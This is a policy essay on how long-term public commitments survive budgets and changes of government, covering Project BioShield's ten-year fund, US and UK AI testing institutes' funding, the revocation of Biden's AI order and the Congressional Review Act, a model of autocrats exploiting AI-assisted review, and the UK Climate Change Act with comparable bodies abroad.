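Federal officials generally cannot promise money that Congress has not yet appropriated, so a health secretary with a one-year budget could offer companies little more than a hope that future Congresses would pay. Congress addressed this in the fiscal 2004 budget by appropriating $5.593 billion for use over ten years. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 then let the health department sign contracts for products up to eight years from delivery, a limit Congress later raised to ten. Each contract fixed a price and a quantity. Companies could receive up to half the money for reaching agreed stages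 of development, and the rest on delivery.

A made-up example shows why the advance money mattered. Suppose a vaccine costs $300 million to develop, has a 40% chance of working, and would earn $1 billion if it did. If payment is certain, the company can expect $400 million on average, so the project is worthwhile. Now suppose that the company depends on eight yearly votes, each with a 95% chance of keeping the money. The chance that all eight succeed is

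0.95⁸ ≈ 66%

The expected income falls to about $265 million, less than the vaccine costs, so the company would have been right to refuse even though Congress would probably have paid.

Congress kept some control over the fund. The health department could commit no more than $890 million in fiscal 2004 (Congressional Research Service, 2006) and no more than $3.4 billion by the end of fiscal 2008 (health department, *Project BioShield Funding*). It could buy only products against threats that the Department of Homeland Security had judged serious enough to affect national security, and the president also had to approve the spending.

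The first big contract failed. In November 2004 the department agreed to pay VaxGen $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a required milestone, and the department cancelled the contract in 2006. Because payment depended on results, taxpayers lost only about $2 million, but they got no new vaccine, and the department bought an older one instead.

| Threat | What BioShield bought by 2013 | Cost |
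|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 29 million doses of the older vaccine, and two treatments | $1,454 million |
| Smallpox | 24 million doses of a vaccine for people who cannot safely take the usual one, and an antiviral drug | $1,085 million |
| Botulism | 200,000 doses of antitoxin | $476 million |
| Radiation | Four drugs | $235 million |
| Nerve agents | A drug for seizures | $58 million |

Most of these products have never been used in a real attack, so the table cannot show how many lives they would save. In 2014 the government still had no countermeasure for many of the threats it considered most serious. But some of the purchases have had wider uses. For example, the smallpox vaccine helped against mpox, a related disease, when it spread in 2022.

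The advance money was never entirely safe from Congress, which had removed $2.291 billion, or 41% of the fund, by 2013. About four-fifths of that, $1.825 billion, went to BARDA to develop the same kinds of product. Another $304 million paid for basic research on biological threats and emerging diseases, $137 million went to pandemic flu, and Congress cancelled only $25 million outright. Companies that already had contracts could rely on them, but those still deciding whether to start work had more reason to worry, because Congress could move money that the department had not yet committed.

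When the ten years ended, Congress went back to voting on the money each year. It let the department keep unspent money from the fiscal 2014 appropriation for later years, which suits purchases that come in bursts. For fiscal 2015 the president asked for $415 million, up from $255 million. A company planning an eight-year project would have struggled to predict the amount for 2020.

Developers told the Congressional Research Service that a long-term fund helped them win over their managers and outside investors. They stood to gain from such a fund, but their argument is consistent with the arithmetic above. The service also pointed out, however, that the Defense Department and NASA buy complicated equipment over many years with yearly budgets. That comparison is less reassuring for vaccines, because a company that builds fighter aircraft knows the government will want some kind of aircraft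 in ten years, whereas the government might lose interest in anthrax altogether.

### Paying for AI testing

The main US body for testing advanced AI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which depends on the yearly Commerce bill (House Science Committee, 2026). CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That sum was a maximum, because the 2026 agreement, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provided "up to" $10 million. NIST received $1.85 billion.

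Members of both parties think this is too little. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, that would put the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year, as reported in Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million, and a draft of the Great American AI Act would have authorised that amount for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. He proposed the same increase for his own bill but withdrew the proposal, saying that nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Neither bill would provide money without a later appropriation.

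The centre's budget has stayed flat as AI has advanced. If Congress adds nothing to the delayed fiscal 2027 bill, the next regular increase could come on 1 October 2027. Some of the AI Futures Project's projections show a superhuman AI researcher existing by then. In that case, the money would arrive just after the systems the centre most needed to test.

The centre also has problems that a larger budget would not fix. By November 2026 it had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. That month, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026) adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

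Britain plans further ahead. Its science department gave the UK AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and planned £60 million a year after that until March 2030, which is after the latest possible date for the next general election (DSIT, 2025). The department described the figures as a guide, and Parliament still approves spending every year, so a new government could change them. But the institute can offer a researcher a three-year job with some confidence that it can pay for the third year.

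A long plan can also go out of date. Those figures were meant only to "maintain current operations", and a fixed £60 million buys a little less each year as prices rise. In October 2026 ministers announced another £120 million for the institute, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If they spread it evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, the institute would have about £100 million a year. The original plan gave the institute a minimum budget, and ministers were still able to add half as much again within a year.

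### A longer fund or a reserve

A three-year fund would help the US centre compete for staff. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the House committee that experts can easily earn more in private companies. The centre could also keep working through a shutdown or a stopgap budget, because an agency can generally keep spending multi-year money that Congress has already approved. At Obernolte's figure of $100 million a year, the fund would cost $300 million, about a twentieth of what Congress set aside for BioShield.

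BioShield's planners asked for too much, since the department used only 59% of the fund for purchases. An AI fund could be too large or too small. Congress could allow for either error by splitting the money. It might give the centre $50 million a year for three years and hold another $150 million in reserve until an AI system passed a stated test, such as carrying out a serious cyber attack without human help. The total would still be $300 million, but the Treasury would keep half if no system passed the test.

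A reserve of this kind would avoid a delay like the months Congress took to approve money for Zika. It would do less to shorten hiring. If new testers take nine months to recruit and train, money released in March would not help until December. A reserve is best suited to things the centre can buy quickly, such as computing time and outside testers, and it is of little use without permanent staff who know what to buy. Someone other than the centre should decide whether a system has passed the test, because the centre would otherwise be deciding whether to increase its own budget. BioShield divided responsibility in a similar way, as one department identified the threats and another bought the drugs.

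BioShield's purchase guarantee is harder to copy. Where it worked, it did so because officials could specify what they wanted, such as a set number of smallpox vaccine doses, and could wait years for it. Governments might one day guarantee to buy equipment that checks what an AI data centre is doing, but if the AI Futures Project's dates are right, there would be no time to develop it from scratch.

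### Why legislatures prefer yearly votes

Legislators have good reason to keep budget periods short, because the yearly vote is one of the few times an agency has to answer their questions. For example, the Senate committee's statement on the health budget requires each agency to submit a spending plan within 45 days after the bill becomes law and to explain any request to move money between programmes. An agency that already has three years of funding can be slower to reply.

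The objection is especially strong for the US centre in late 2026. If the White House is informally directing the centre's staff and the public no longer sees its findings, Democrats in the new Congress may want to withhold money until that changes. A large fund with no conditions would take away their power to do so just as they gained it.

But Congress keeps control of money it grants for several years. It took back two-fifths of BioShield's fund through ordinary spending laws, and it could do the same to an AI fund. If Congress deadlocks, a yearly budget leaves the centre frozen at $10 million or closed by a shutdown, while a three-year fund lets it keep operating unless its critics have the votes to stop it. Congress has been deadlocked on AI for most of the past three years, so this difference probably matters more than the size of any single budget.

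Congress could answer much of the objection by attaching conditions to the fund. It could pay the money in automatic yearly instalments as long as the centre reports to its oversight committees and publishes its test results, except for details that would help an attacker. The earliest regular chance to do this is the Commerce bill for fiscal 2027, which is overdue, so senators could still change the draft in November.

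## What happens to AI policy when the government changes

Money that Congress has set aside can remain available after an election, but a new president may scrap the policy it pays for. How quickly the president can do this depends on the policy's legal form. President Biden's main AI policy was an executive order, and President Trump revoked it on the day he took office, 20 January 2025.

### How a new government undoes old policy

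An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote, so the next president can cancel it with a signature. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) cancelled the previous president's AI order along with many others, 78 orders and memoranda in total according to the White House's later *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

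A regulation is a binding rule that an agency makes under powers Congress has given it. Congress has a shortcut for overturning recent ones, the Congressional Review Act of 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act (CRA)* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The agency sends the finished regulation to both chambers.
2. A member introduces a resolution of disapproval within 60 days, not counting long recesses.
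3. If a Senate committee has not acted after 20 days, 30 senators can take the resolution out of its hands.
4. The Senate debates for up to ten hours and decides by simple majority, so opponents cannot insist on 60 votes. The House votes too.
5. If the president signs, the regulation is void, as though it had never taken effect. The agency cannot issue a substantially similar one unless Congress passes a law allowing it.

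Presidents rarely sign a repeal of their own agencies' regulations, so the Congressional Review Act matters most just after the White House changes party. If an agency submits a regulation in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets another chance to review it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) estimated that this period would begin on 1 August in 2024. If the 2028 calendar is similar, a new Congress and president could quickly repeal any AI regulation submitted after July 2028. The advocacy group Center for Progressive Reform found that 15 such repeals took 48 days on average.

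Congress overturned one regulation this way before 2017, 16 in 2017–18, three in 2021–22 and 23 in 2025–26. It has also begun to overturn older actions. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) explains that agencies often don't submit guidance and similar documents to Congress, so the 60 days never start. If Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), later decides that such a document counts as a rule, the 60 days start then. In April 2026 Congress used this route to overturn a mining ban in Minnesota, which, according to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*, dated from January 2023. An AI agency that wants its testing guidance to last should therefore send it to Congress at once.

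The ban on similar regulations can make a late rule worse than none. Suppose an agency rushed out a licensing system in October 2028 and the next Congress overturned it. A later president who wanted licensing would probably need a new law, even though an existing power might have been enough if the agency had not issued the rule.

To repeal an older regulation, an agency generally has to repeat the process that created it, which Harvard EELP's *A Step-by-Step Guide to Agency Rulemaking and Rule Rollbacks* (2025) describes. The agency drafts a proposal, and a White House office reviews it, usually within 90 days. The public then has 30 to 90 days to comment. The agency answers significant comments and sends the final version back for another review of up to 90 days. A major regulation takes effect at least 60 days after publication. The think tank American Action Forum found that the Obama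 administration's largest deregulatory measures took 1.5 years on average, compared with 2.3 years for its most burdensome rules.

Agencies can skip the proposal and public comments if they have "good cause", such as an emergency, but they seldom do so for major rules. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) counted between two and ten major rules a year issued without a prior proposal, outside the pandemic.

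Statutes are the hardest kind of policy to undo, which is why campaigners have tried to put long-term climate targets into law. Repeal takes a majority in the House, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. But a new government can weaken a statute without repealing it, for example by cutting enforcement funding or replacing the head of the agency in charge.

| Policy | Who can undo it | Usual time |
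|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president alone | One day |
| Recent regulation | Simple majorities in Congress, and the president | Weeks to a few months |
| Older regulation | The agency that made it | One to two years |
| Statute | Congress, usually with 60 senators, and the president | No usual time, and often never |

A typical large regulation has to begin in a president's first year to be safe from easy repeal by the next Congress. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) cites a study by the campaign group Public Citizen, which found that an economically significant rule takes about two and a half years to complete. The period of easy repeal begins about three and a half years into a presidential term. At that pace, a rule begun in December 2026 would be finished in the middle of 2029, under another president.

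### The 2023 order on AI

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. It told the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most capable AI models, those that could pose a serious risk to national security or public health. The Federal Register (2024) lists what they had to disclose:

- their training plans, and how they protected the training from attack
- who held the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, and how they guarded them
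- the results of *red-team* tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. The order needed no new law because it relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence.

On 26 January 2024, less than three months after Biden's executive order on AI, the Commerce Department sent companies a mandatory survey. In September it proposed a regulation, open for public comment until 11 October, that would have required quarterly reports covering the past three months and plans for the next six. According to ARI's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, the Biden administration left office without publishing a final version. IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order* reports that Trump's revocation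 of the order halted both the rulemaking and the duty to submit test results.

Finishing the regulation would have helped only a little. The department proposed it on 11 September, after the estimated 1 August cut-off, so the new Republican Congress could have voided the final version by simple majority and blocked any close copy. But members of both chambers would have had to vote openly against safety reporting. To meet the cut-off, the department would have had to finish the regulation within nine months of Biden's order, far faster than agencies usually do.

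Some of the Biden administration's work on AI outlasted its 2023 executive order. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told IAPP that completed reports and recommendations would probably stay in place unless agencies tried to replace them. *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* notes that Trump's first-day list of revoked orders left out Biden's January 2025 order on AI infrastructure. In a further order on 23 January, Trump told advisers to look for anything done under the 2023 order that might obstruct the new policy, according to the National Law Review's *The Impact of AI Executive Order's Revocation Remains Uncertain*.

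### The AI Safety Institute

Biden's Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to test advanced models and develop safety standards. No statute defined the institute's job, so the department could change that job without Congress's approval. In June 2025 Trump's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and complained that regulation had held innovators back in the name of national security.

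The department made the centre the AI industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. The centre still had to look for national security dangers, such as AI systems that could help with cyber attacks or biological weapons. It also had to assess foreign AI systems and resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. The testing work probably survived because a government that disliked AI regulation could still use it.

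In 2026, under the same president, the centre changed its name for a second time and the White House informally directed its staff. A body with no statute of its own can therefore lose its independence even without a change of government.

### A model of what a successor inherits

Safeguards can also survive a change of government and help a new leader abuse power. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models how this could happen when governments use AI for their own decisions, such as whom to investigate or who qualifies for a benefit. It does not cover rules for AI companies.

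The model has three stages. Lawmakers first set safeguards, such as limits on officials' access to the AI system, a separation between those who review decisions and those who carry them out, and quick ways to reverse abuses. Then "institutions", meaning a legislature, agency or coalition acting in good faith, choose how many decisions to run through AI (the *scale*, x) and how far to standardise the review of those decisions (the *codification*, s). Finally, a new executive takes over, and with probability δ it is an autocrat who wants to escape the checks on its power.

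The review either passes an action or flags it. Consistent criteria make open lawbreaking easier to catch, but they also let an insider learn what will pass. An autocrat can submit a plan, see it flagged, reword it and try again, all within the letter of the rules. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, doing damage and lasting long enough to matter. With 50 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Limiting the attempts to ten would cut that chance to about 10%.

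Peterson summarises the chance that an autocrat breaks democratic control as

F = 1 − (1 − F₀)e^(−μ), where μ = μ₀ + ηxs

F₀ is the chance that open abuse succeeds. The other term, μ, measures the danger from abuse within the rules. Part of it, μ₀, would exist without the AI system, and η measures how easily insiders can exploit the system. Safeguards lower all three. The table uses invented numbers (a scale of 0.8, μ₀ = 0.05, and η = 1) and assumes that open abuse becomes harder as codification rises.

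| Codification, s | Open abuse succeeds | Abuse within the rules succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 36% | 44% |
| 1 | 0% | 57% | 57% |

Some standardisation makes the country safer, but too much makes it less safe than having none. If stronger safeguards halved η, the last figure would fall from 57% to 36%.

The institutions weigh the benefits of AI administration against its costs and the expected loss from an autocrat, δΩF, where Ω is the harm if democratic control fails. Pressure to save money pushes them to use AI on a larger scale. Human reviewers can check only so many doubtful cases, so a larger system needs more standardised review. Safeguards take longer to build than the system itself, so even a well-meaning government can end up with a dangerous system. A later democratic government may dismantle only part of it, because rebuilding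 is expensive.

These results depend on each extra round of standardisation deterring less open abuse than the last and leaving plenty of legal grey areas to exploit. Peterson accepts that the danger from standardisation could disappear if clearer rules removed those grey areas fast enough. The model also treats the two kinds of abuse as independent, and Peterson offers predictions for others to test rather than data. In the model, records for courts and auditors always reduce the risk, whereas predictable feedback to insiders raises it. A government can keep full records while restricting who sees why the system flagged a plan.

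### Whether the 2028 primaries will decide who governs

If policy depends so heavily on the president, people worried about AI might do best to influence who becomes president. Herd (2026) argues in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* that AI is unpopular enough for both parties' nominees to sound cautious by the general election. Voters could then struggle to tell which of them meant it, so the real choice would come in the primaries. Campaigners would have until the end of 2027 to find or persuade candidates. A sincerely cautious president could use executive powers to slow AI development without waiting for Congress.

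One reader objected to the essay by citing polling in which a third of voters named the economy as their top issue and 7% named immigration, while AI was not on the list. Herd agreed that the argument depends on AI becoming more important to voters, but said opinion can change as suddenly as it did before the Covid-19 lockdowns. The November exit poll on AI and data centres gives Herd some support.

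Another reader feared that any candidate who raised AI safety would turn it into a party issue. Herd thought this less likely in primaries, where the opponents belong to the same party. But Leicht expects primary candidates to have reasons to block a compromise in Congress, so a primary that produced a more careful president could also delay a law.

The choice of candidates may also be limited. A reader who reviewed the front-runners in prediction markets found none who clearly took the danger of extinction seriously and would also avoid an arms race, but thought the candidates had two years to learn. Others wanted to put the effort into immediate action instead, such as making companies liable for harm.

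The strongest objection to Herd's argument is timing. The winner of the 2028 presidential election takes office on 20 January 2029. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, as Lifland and colleagues expect, the primaries will come too late to affect who governs then. If AI arrives around 2050, several later elections will matter more. Herd's argument applies best if AI arrives between 2029 and 2033, a period that includes Sentinel's earlier median estimate of 2031. Arrival in that period is plausible enough to justify questioning candidates about AI, but not neglecting the current government.

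### When a policy should survive an election

The dispute over chip exports shows how a change of government can correct a policy and still leave a gap. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a framework that divided the world into three tiers for access to AI chips. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the chip industry vehemently opposed it, while Anthropic wanted stronger controls. The Trump administration halted it in May 2025 and promised something simpler. Freifeld (2026) reports that the Commerce Department sent a new draft to other agencies in late February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March. People familiar with the new draft thought it also seemed burdensome. The government had stopped the old framework four months after its release, but after fourteen months it still had not replaced it.

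If Biden's framework was a mistake, voters benefited from a government that could drop it quickly. The 2024 Republican platform also gave them fair warning by promising to repeal the 2023 AI order. Biden issued that order without a vote in Congress, so its supporters can hardly object on principle that Trump revoked it the same way. If election winners could not change AI policy, voters would have less say over a technology that affects their jobs and safety.

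A new government can restore a cancelled limit on AI companies faster than it can rebuild a team of expert testers. If reporting lapses, it also cannot go back and act on warnings that the missing reports might have contained. The case for protecting policies from changes of government is therefore strongest for reporting duties and testing staff, which either party can use, and weaker for detailed limits on what companies may build, since the people who write them may misjudge the technology. Congress could put a reporting duty into statute and let each administration decide which models the duty covers. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal similarly set a fixed duty to report every quarter, with technical thresholds that the department expected to update as AI advanced.

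## Long-term targets and advisory bodies in climate policy

Britain has tried to hold successive governments to one climate policy by writing a target into law. The *Climate Change Act 2008* established five-year limits on the country's emissions and an expert committee to advise on them. Only four countries had a framework climate law of this kind in 2008. By October 2025, 69 did, according to Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2025).

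### How the Climate Change Act works

Two Friends of the Earth campaigners drafted the first version of what became the UK's Climate Change Act in 2005. The Labour government saw no need for a law until David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, took up the idea in 2006 and pressed the prime minister to act. In the main vote in October 2008, 465 MPs supported the bill and five opposed it.

The act originally required emissions in 2050 to be at least 80% below their 1990 level. In 2019 a Conservative government raised this to 100%, or *net zero*, which means that the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. To get there, the act sets up a repeating sequence:

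1. The Climate Change Committee recommends a *carbon budget*, a limit on total emissions over five years.
2. The minister responsible proposes a level to Parliament. If it differs from the committee's figure, the minister must publish the reasons.
3. Both Houses vote. The deadline is 30 June in the twelfth year before the period begins, so the budget for 2038–2042 was due by 30 June 2026.
4. Ministers prepare policies to meet the budget and publish them.
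5. The committee reports to Parliament every year on progress, and the government has to reply.

The UK's Climate Change Committee advises ministers, who make the decisions. It cannot tax, spend or give orders to companies, and the government sets its funding. Ministers must respond to its recommendations but can reject all of them. David Cameron, as opposition leader, had wanted an independent body that could adjust the targets itself, but the Labour government refused.

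The long notice gives businesses time to plan their investments. It also makes a budget easier to pass, because most of the MPs who vote for it will not have to carry it out. Britain will hold at least two general elections before the 2038–2042 budget begins and at least three before the committee assesses the result in 2044. A government that cared only about re-election would risk almost nothing by voting for such a budget, so the vote is weak evidence that anyone will enforce it.

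*Carbon emissions regulation in the UK* (Diski and Collington, 2024) reports that when Parliament was debating the bill, the Conservatives wanted yearly targets because responsibility for failure under five-year budgets could be "shunted on from one government to another". Three prime ministers from two parties have already held office during the current budget, which runs from 2023 to 2027, so each could blame the others if Britain missed it.

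The courts can step in earlier if someone sues. In July 2022 the High Court ruled that the government's plan for meeting its carbon budgets was unlawful because it lacked detail. Ministers published a new plan in March 2023, which the court also found unlawful in May 2024. A third followed in October 2025, four years after the first. The judges could make ministers write a better plan but could not write it themselves, and the act has no penalty for missing a budget. The threat of a lawsuit may still help, since one of Diski and Collington's interviewees said the government considers it when making decisions.

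### Emissions since 2008

The table combines figures from the Climate Change Committee's *Climate action* and its latest yearly assessment, *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026). The limits are in millions of tonnes of carbon dioxide or the equivalent in other gases. The last two limits include international flights and shipping.

| Period | Limit | Cut from 1990 | Result or outlook |
|---|---|---|---|
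| 2008–2012 | 3,018 | 26% | Met |
| 2013–2017 | 2,782 | 32% | Met |
| 2018–2022 | 2,544 | 38% | Met |
| 2023–2027 | 1,950 | 52% | Well on track |
| 2028–2032 | 1,725 | 58% | Credible policies in place |
| 2033–2037 | 965 | 78% | Plans with at most some risks cover about three-fifths of the cuts |
| 2038–2042 | 535 | 87% | Parliament set the limit in June 2026 |

Britain emitted 2,153 million tonnes in the third budget period, 15% less than the limit. The gap may reflect a loose limit more than effective policy. Someone who helped design the act told Diski and Collington that the first three budgets were, in hindsight, "basically pointless" because they required so little.

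Easy budgets also create a loophole because the act lets ministers carry unused emissions forward. In 2019 the government carried 88 million tonnes into the third budget against the committee's advice, then promised not to use them, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Future emissions targets must not be loosened* (2024). The third budget left a surplus of 391 million tonnes. Carrying it forward would have loosened the fourth budget by 20%, and the committee again advised against it. Claire Coutinho, then the Conservative energy secretary, replied in the UK Government's *Final statement for the third carbon budget* that Britain would beat the fourth budget without carrying emissions forward. The committee's advice may have helped, but the government had little use for the surplus because it already expected to beat the next budget.

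British emissions are now about half their 1990 level, but it is hard to say how much of the fall is due to the act. Emissions were already falling in 2008. Power companies had been switching from coal to gas since the 1990s, and manufacturing had shrunk. Diski and Collington cite an estimate that European Union policies account for about 40% of the reduction between 1990 and 2016. Some emissions also moved abroad. At a time when emissions within Britain's borders had fallen 49% since 1990, the total including imported goods, flights and shipping had fallen 36%.

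Subtracting all of this would understate the act's effect. Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the emissions cuts since 2008, and part of that came from subsidies for wind and solar power, which the committee's work helped to justify. A fair estimate would require knowing what would have happened in Britain without the act. At most, the record supports the conclusion that the act probably helped, by an amount nobody has measured well.

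The next emissions cuts will be a harder test of Britain's system of climate targets. Most people never noticed which fuel their power station burned, but 93% of emissions now come from outside electricity supply, and cutting them means changing people's cars and boilers. The October 2025 plan projects slower progress on transport and buildings than the previous government's plan did. For Britain's 2030 pledge under the Paris climate agreement, which is separate from the carbon budgets, credible plans cover 44% of the necessary cuts, and 17% have no plan. Scotland's government has already dropped a legal commitment to cut emissions by 75% by 2030 after it became too hard to meet.

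### How often ministers took the advice

Between 2009 and 2020 the committee made 700 recommendations in its progress reports. Dudley, Holmes and colleagues examined the government's written replies to 592 of them and classed 23% as acceptances, very few of them full acceptances (*The policy impact of climate change advisory bodies*, 2026). CAST's summary of the same research, *When do policymakers accept and reject policy recommendations?* (2025), gives separate figures for recommendations on cutting emissions and on adapting to a warmer climate.

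| Subject | Replies | Rejected | Non-committal | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting emissions | 484 | 47% | 31% | 22% |
| Adapting to climate change | 108 | 49% | 24% | 27% |

The figures in the last column are what remains after the other two. They measure what the government wrote, which can differ from what it did. A department can accept a recommendation and then not act on it, or reject one and adopt something similar two years later under another name.

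Ministers have been more willing to follow advice on the overall targets. They adopted net zero on the committee's recommendation, and Parliament set both the third and the seventh carbon budgets at the level the committee advised. A distant total does not commit anyone to a particular unpopular measure. Dudley and colleagues found a similar preference for vagueness, since recommendations without numerical targets were more likely to be accepted.

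Repeating recommendations also seems to help. Among those on adaptation, repeated ones were nearly five times more likely to succeed than new ones. The committee may have repeated the proposals it thought ministers were starting to accept, in which case the effect of repetition was smaller than this difference. But a department could plausibly need several years to find the money and the political will.

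The committee also influences people outside the government. Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan (2021) found in *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* that politicians mostly treated the committee as a trusted source of information and used its analysis to criticise ministers or argue for stronger policy. They found little sign that governments used it to justify decisions already made. A count of accepted recommendations would miss this influence on debate, which may be the more important kind. Backbench MPs can't easily check a government's emissions forecast themselves, but they can cite the committee's assessment of it.

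### The pledge to repeal the act

One British Parliament cannot bind the next, so a later majority can repeal the Climate Change Act 2008. For 17 years neither main party wanted to, but on 2 October 2025 the Conservatives, led by Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal it if they won the next election.

The Conservative Party says in *Repeal the Climate Change Act* (2025) that the act is "forcing Ministers to adopt policies which are making people poorer". The party says it still intends to tackle climate change, but would replace the act with a strategy that puts cheap energy first. Its case is partly about cost and partly about democracy, since voters expect the ministers they elect to be free to change course.

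Carbon Brief replies that the act does not tell ministers which policies to adopt, and that ministers often ignore the committee. It also cites the committee's estimate that reaching net zero would cost about 0.2% of national income, or roughly £70 per person a year. *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act* (Ward, 2025) also disputes the party's account. Murray's *'A reckless decision': Conservatives pledge to repeal Climate Change Act* reports that Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who introduced the net zero target, called the pledge to repeal the act a "retrograde step", and that business and environmental groups condemned it.

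The replies are right about the committee but don't fully answer the democratic complaint. A government that takes office in 2034 can choose how to meet the 2038–2042 budget, but it will inherit a limit that MPs set in 2026, and a judge can reject its plan for lacking substance. It could ask Parliament to loosen the budget only if circumstances had changed significantly. One of Diski and Collington's interviewees foresaw this kind of backlash and worried that people would feel governed by experts "without electoral authority".

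Any government with a majority can repeal the act, which is the democratic remedy, so the act does little to stop a government that wants to abandon climate policy openly. It mainly constrains governments that claim to support the target while putting off the work. It makes them publish a plan and then answer to the committee, Parliament and sometimes a court, which seems a reasonable and modest thing for a law to do.

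A repeal bill would have to pass both Houses of Parliament. The barrister Estelle Dehon told Carbon Brief that repeal without similar new commitments would breach several of Britain's international obligations. Britain's trade agreement with the European Union also has rules against weakening climate protection. These obligations and rules would discourage repeal but not prevent it.

Votes in Parliament already show the loss of agreement between the parties. In 2008, 131 Conservative MPs voted for the act. On 24 June 2026 the House of Commons approved the seventh carbon budget by 329 votes to 93. TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) shows that all 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it, as did all six from Reform UK, a right-wing party that also wants to drop net zero. The UK Parliament's *Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026) records that the House of Lords had voted 61 to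 60 the day before to regret the budget, though this vote had no legal effect.

The act remains in force. The prime minister resigned just before the Commons vote (Carbon Brief, *CCC*, 2026), but the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, says he is "determined" to reach the 2050 target (Dennis, *Andy Burnham reaffirms commitment to 2050 net zero target*, 2026). A backbencher's bill to repeal the act is before the Commons, but such bills rarely pass without the government's help. The main danger to the act is the general election due by August 2029. *Cop out?* (Paul, 2026) reports that the cost of living has pushed climate change down the list of priorities for voters and for many politicians.

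### Australia's carbon price

Australia shows how quickly a new government can remove a climate policy that the parties never agreed on. In July 2012 a Labor government began charging large polluters A$23 for each tonne of carbon dioxide. Tony Abbott, who led the conservative opposition, promised to "axe the tax" and won the election of September 2013. Parliament repealed the price in July 2014. The repeal took ten months mainly because Labor and the Greens could block it in the Senate until newly elected senators took their seats that month.

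The two policies also differed in how visible their costs were. Australia's carbon price raised electricity bills from its first year, and its opponents could name the amount. The British act imposed no immediate charge. Voters paid for it later and indirectly, through dozens of separate measures, many of which might have existed without it. A policy with an immediate, visible price needs stronger agreement between parties to survive, but the carbon price had less of it than the British act did.

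Australia's Climate Change Authority, which advises on emissions targets, outlived the country's carbon price. Abbott's government tried to abolish both, but could not get the bill to abolish the authority through the Senate. When Labor returned to power in 2022, it put new targets into law and gave the authority a role in advising on them. An advisory body costs little and imposes no obligations, so fewer people have a reason to fight for its removal, but this also limits what it can achieve while a hostile government is in office.

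### Bodies that speak for future people

Some countries have created institutions to represent people who cannot vote yet. They vary mainly in how far they can interfere with current politicians.

Finland's Committee for the Future is the oldest of the three discussed here. Parliament set it up in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Its 17 members are ordinary MPs from different parties. Once each term, the government submits a report on Finland's long-term future, and the committee drafts Parliament's response. It also studies new technologies. It rarely handles bills and cannot block them. Its effect is difficult to trace because it works mainly by informing legislators, and nobody can say how they would have voted without it.

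A 2015 law created the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales. The commissioner serves for seven years, longer than a term of the Welsh parliament, and can review how public bodies take account of the long term. Public bodies must publish a reply to the commissioner's recommendations, and must follow them unless they have a good reason not to or choose another way to achieve the same result. This duty is stronger than the one British ministers owe to the Climate Change Committee, although the commissioner can't fine anyone or cancel a decision.

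The best-known case involving the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales is a motorway the Welsh government planned to build around Newport. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued against it. In June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, cancelled the road, even though the inspector who ran the public inquiry had supported it. Supporters of the commissioner often count this as a success. But Drakeford's stated reasons included the cost, well over £1 billion, which might have been enough by itself to make him cancel the road.

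Israel gave its commissioner more influence over legislation. From 2001 the Commission for Future Generations, part of the Israeli parliament, could demand information from ministries, give opinions on bills in many fields, and ask for time to prepare those opinions. Since a short delay can kill a bill at the end of a session, this gave the commissioner, a retired judge, Shlomo Shoham, some bargaining power. Some members of parliament resented the interference and the expense. Parliament appointed no successor when Shoham's term ended in 2006, and it abolished the commission in 2010.

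Politicians seem more willing to tolerate a body that represents long-term interests if it can't obstruct them. Of the three bodies, the one that could delay legislation lasted five working years, while the one that mostly writes reports has lasted more than thirty. However, three bodies in three political systems are too few to establish a rule.

### An AI version

In *New rules?*, Smakman and Davies (2024) drew lessons for AI from how Britain governs other complex technologies. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, *Rethinking the UK's approach to AI regulation*, they want an expert body like the Climate Change Committee, with clear goals and a way to track progress towards them. They expect political support for AI safety to rise and fall as it did for climate policy, and want regulators to be protected before it falls.

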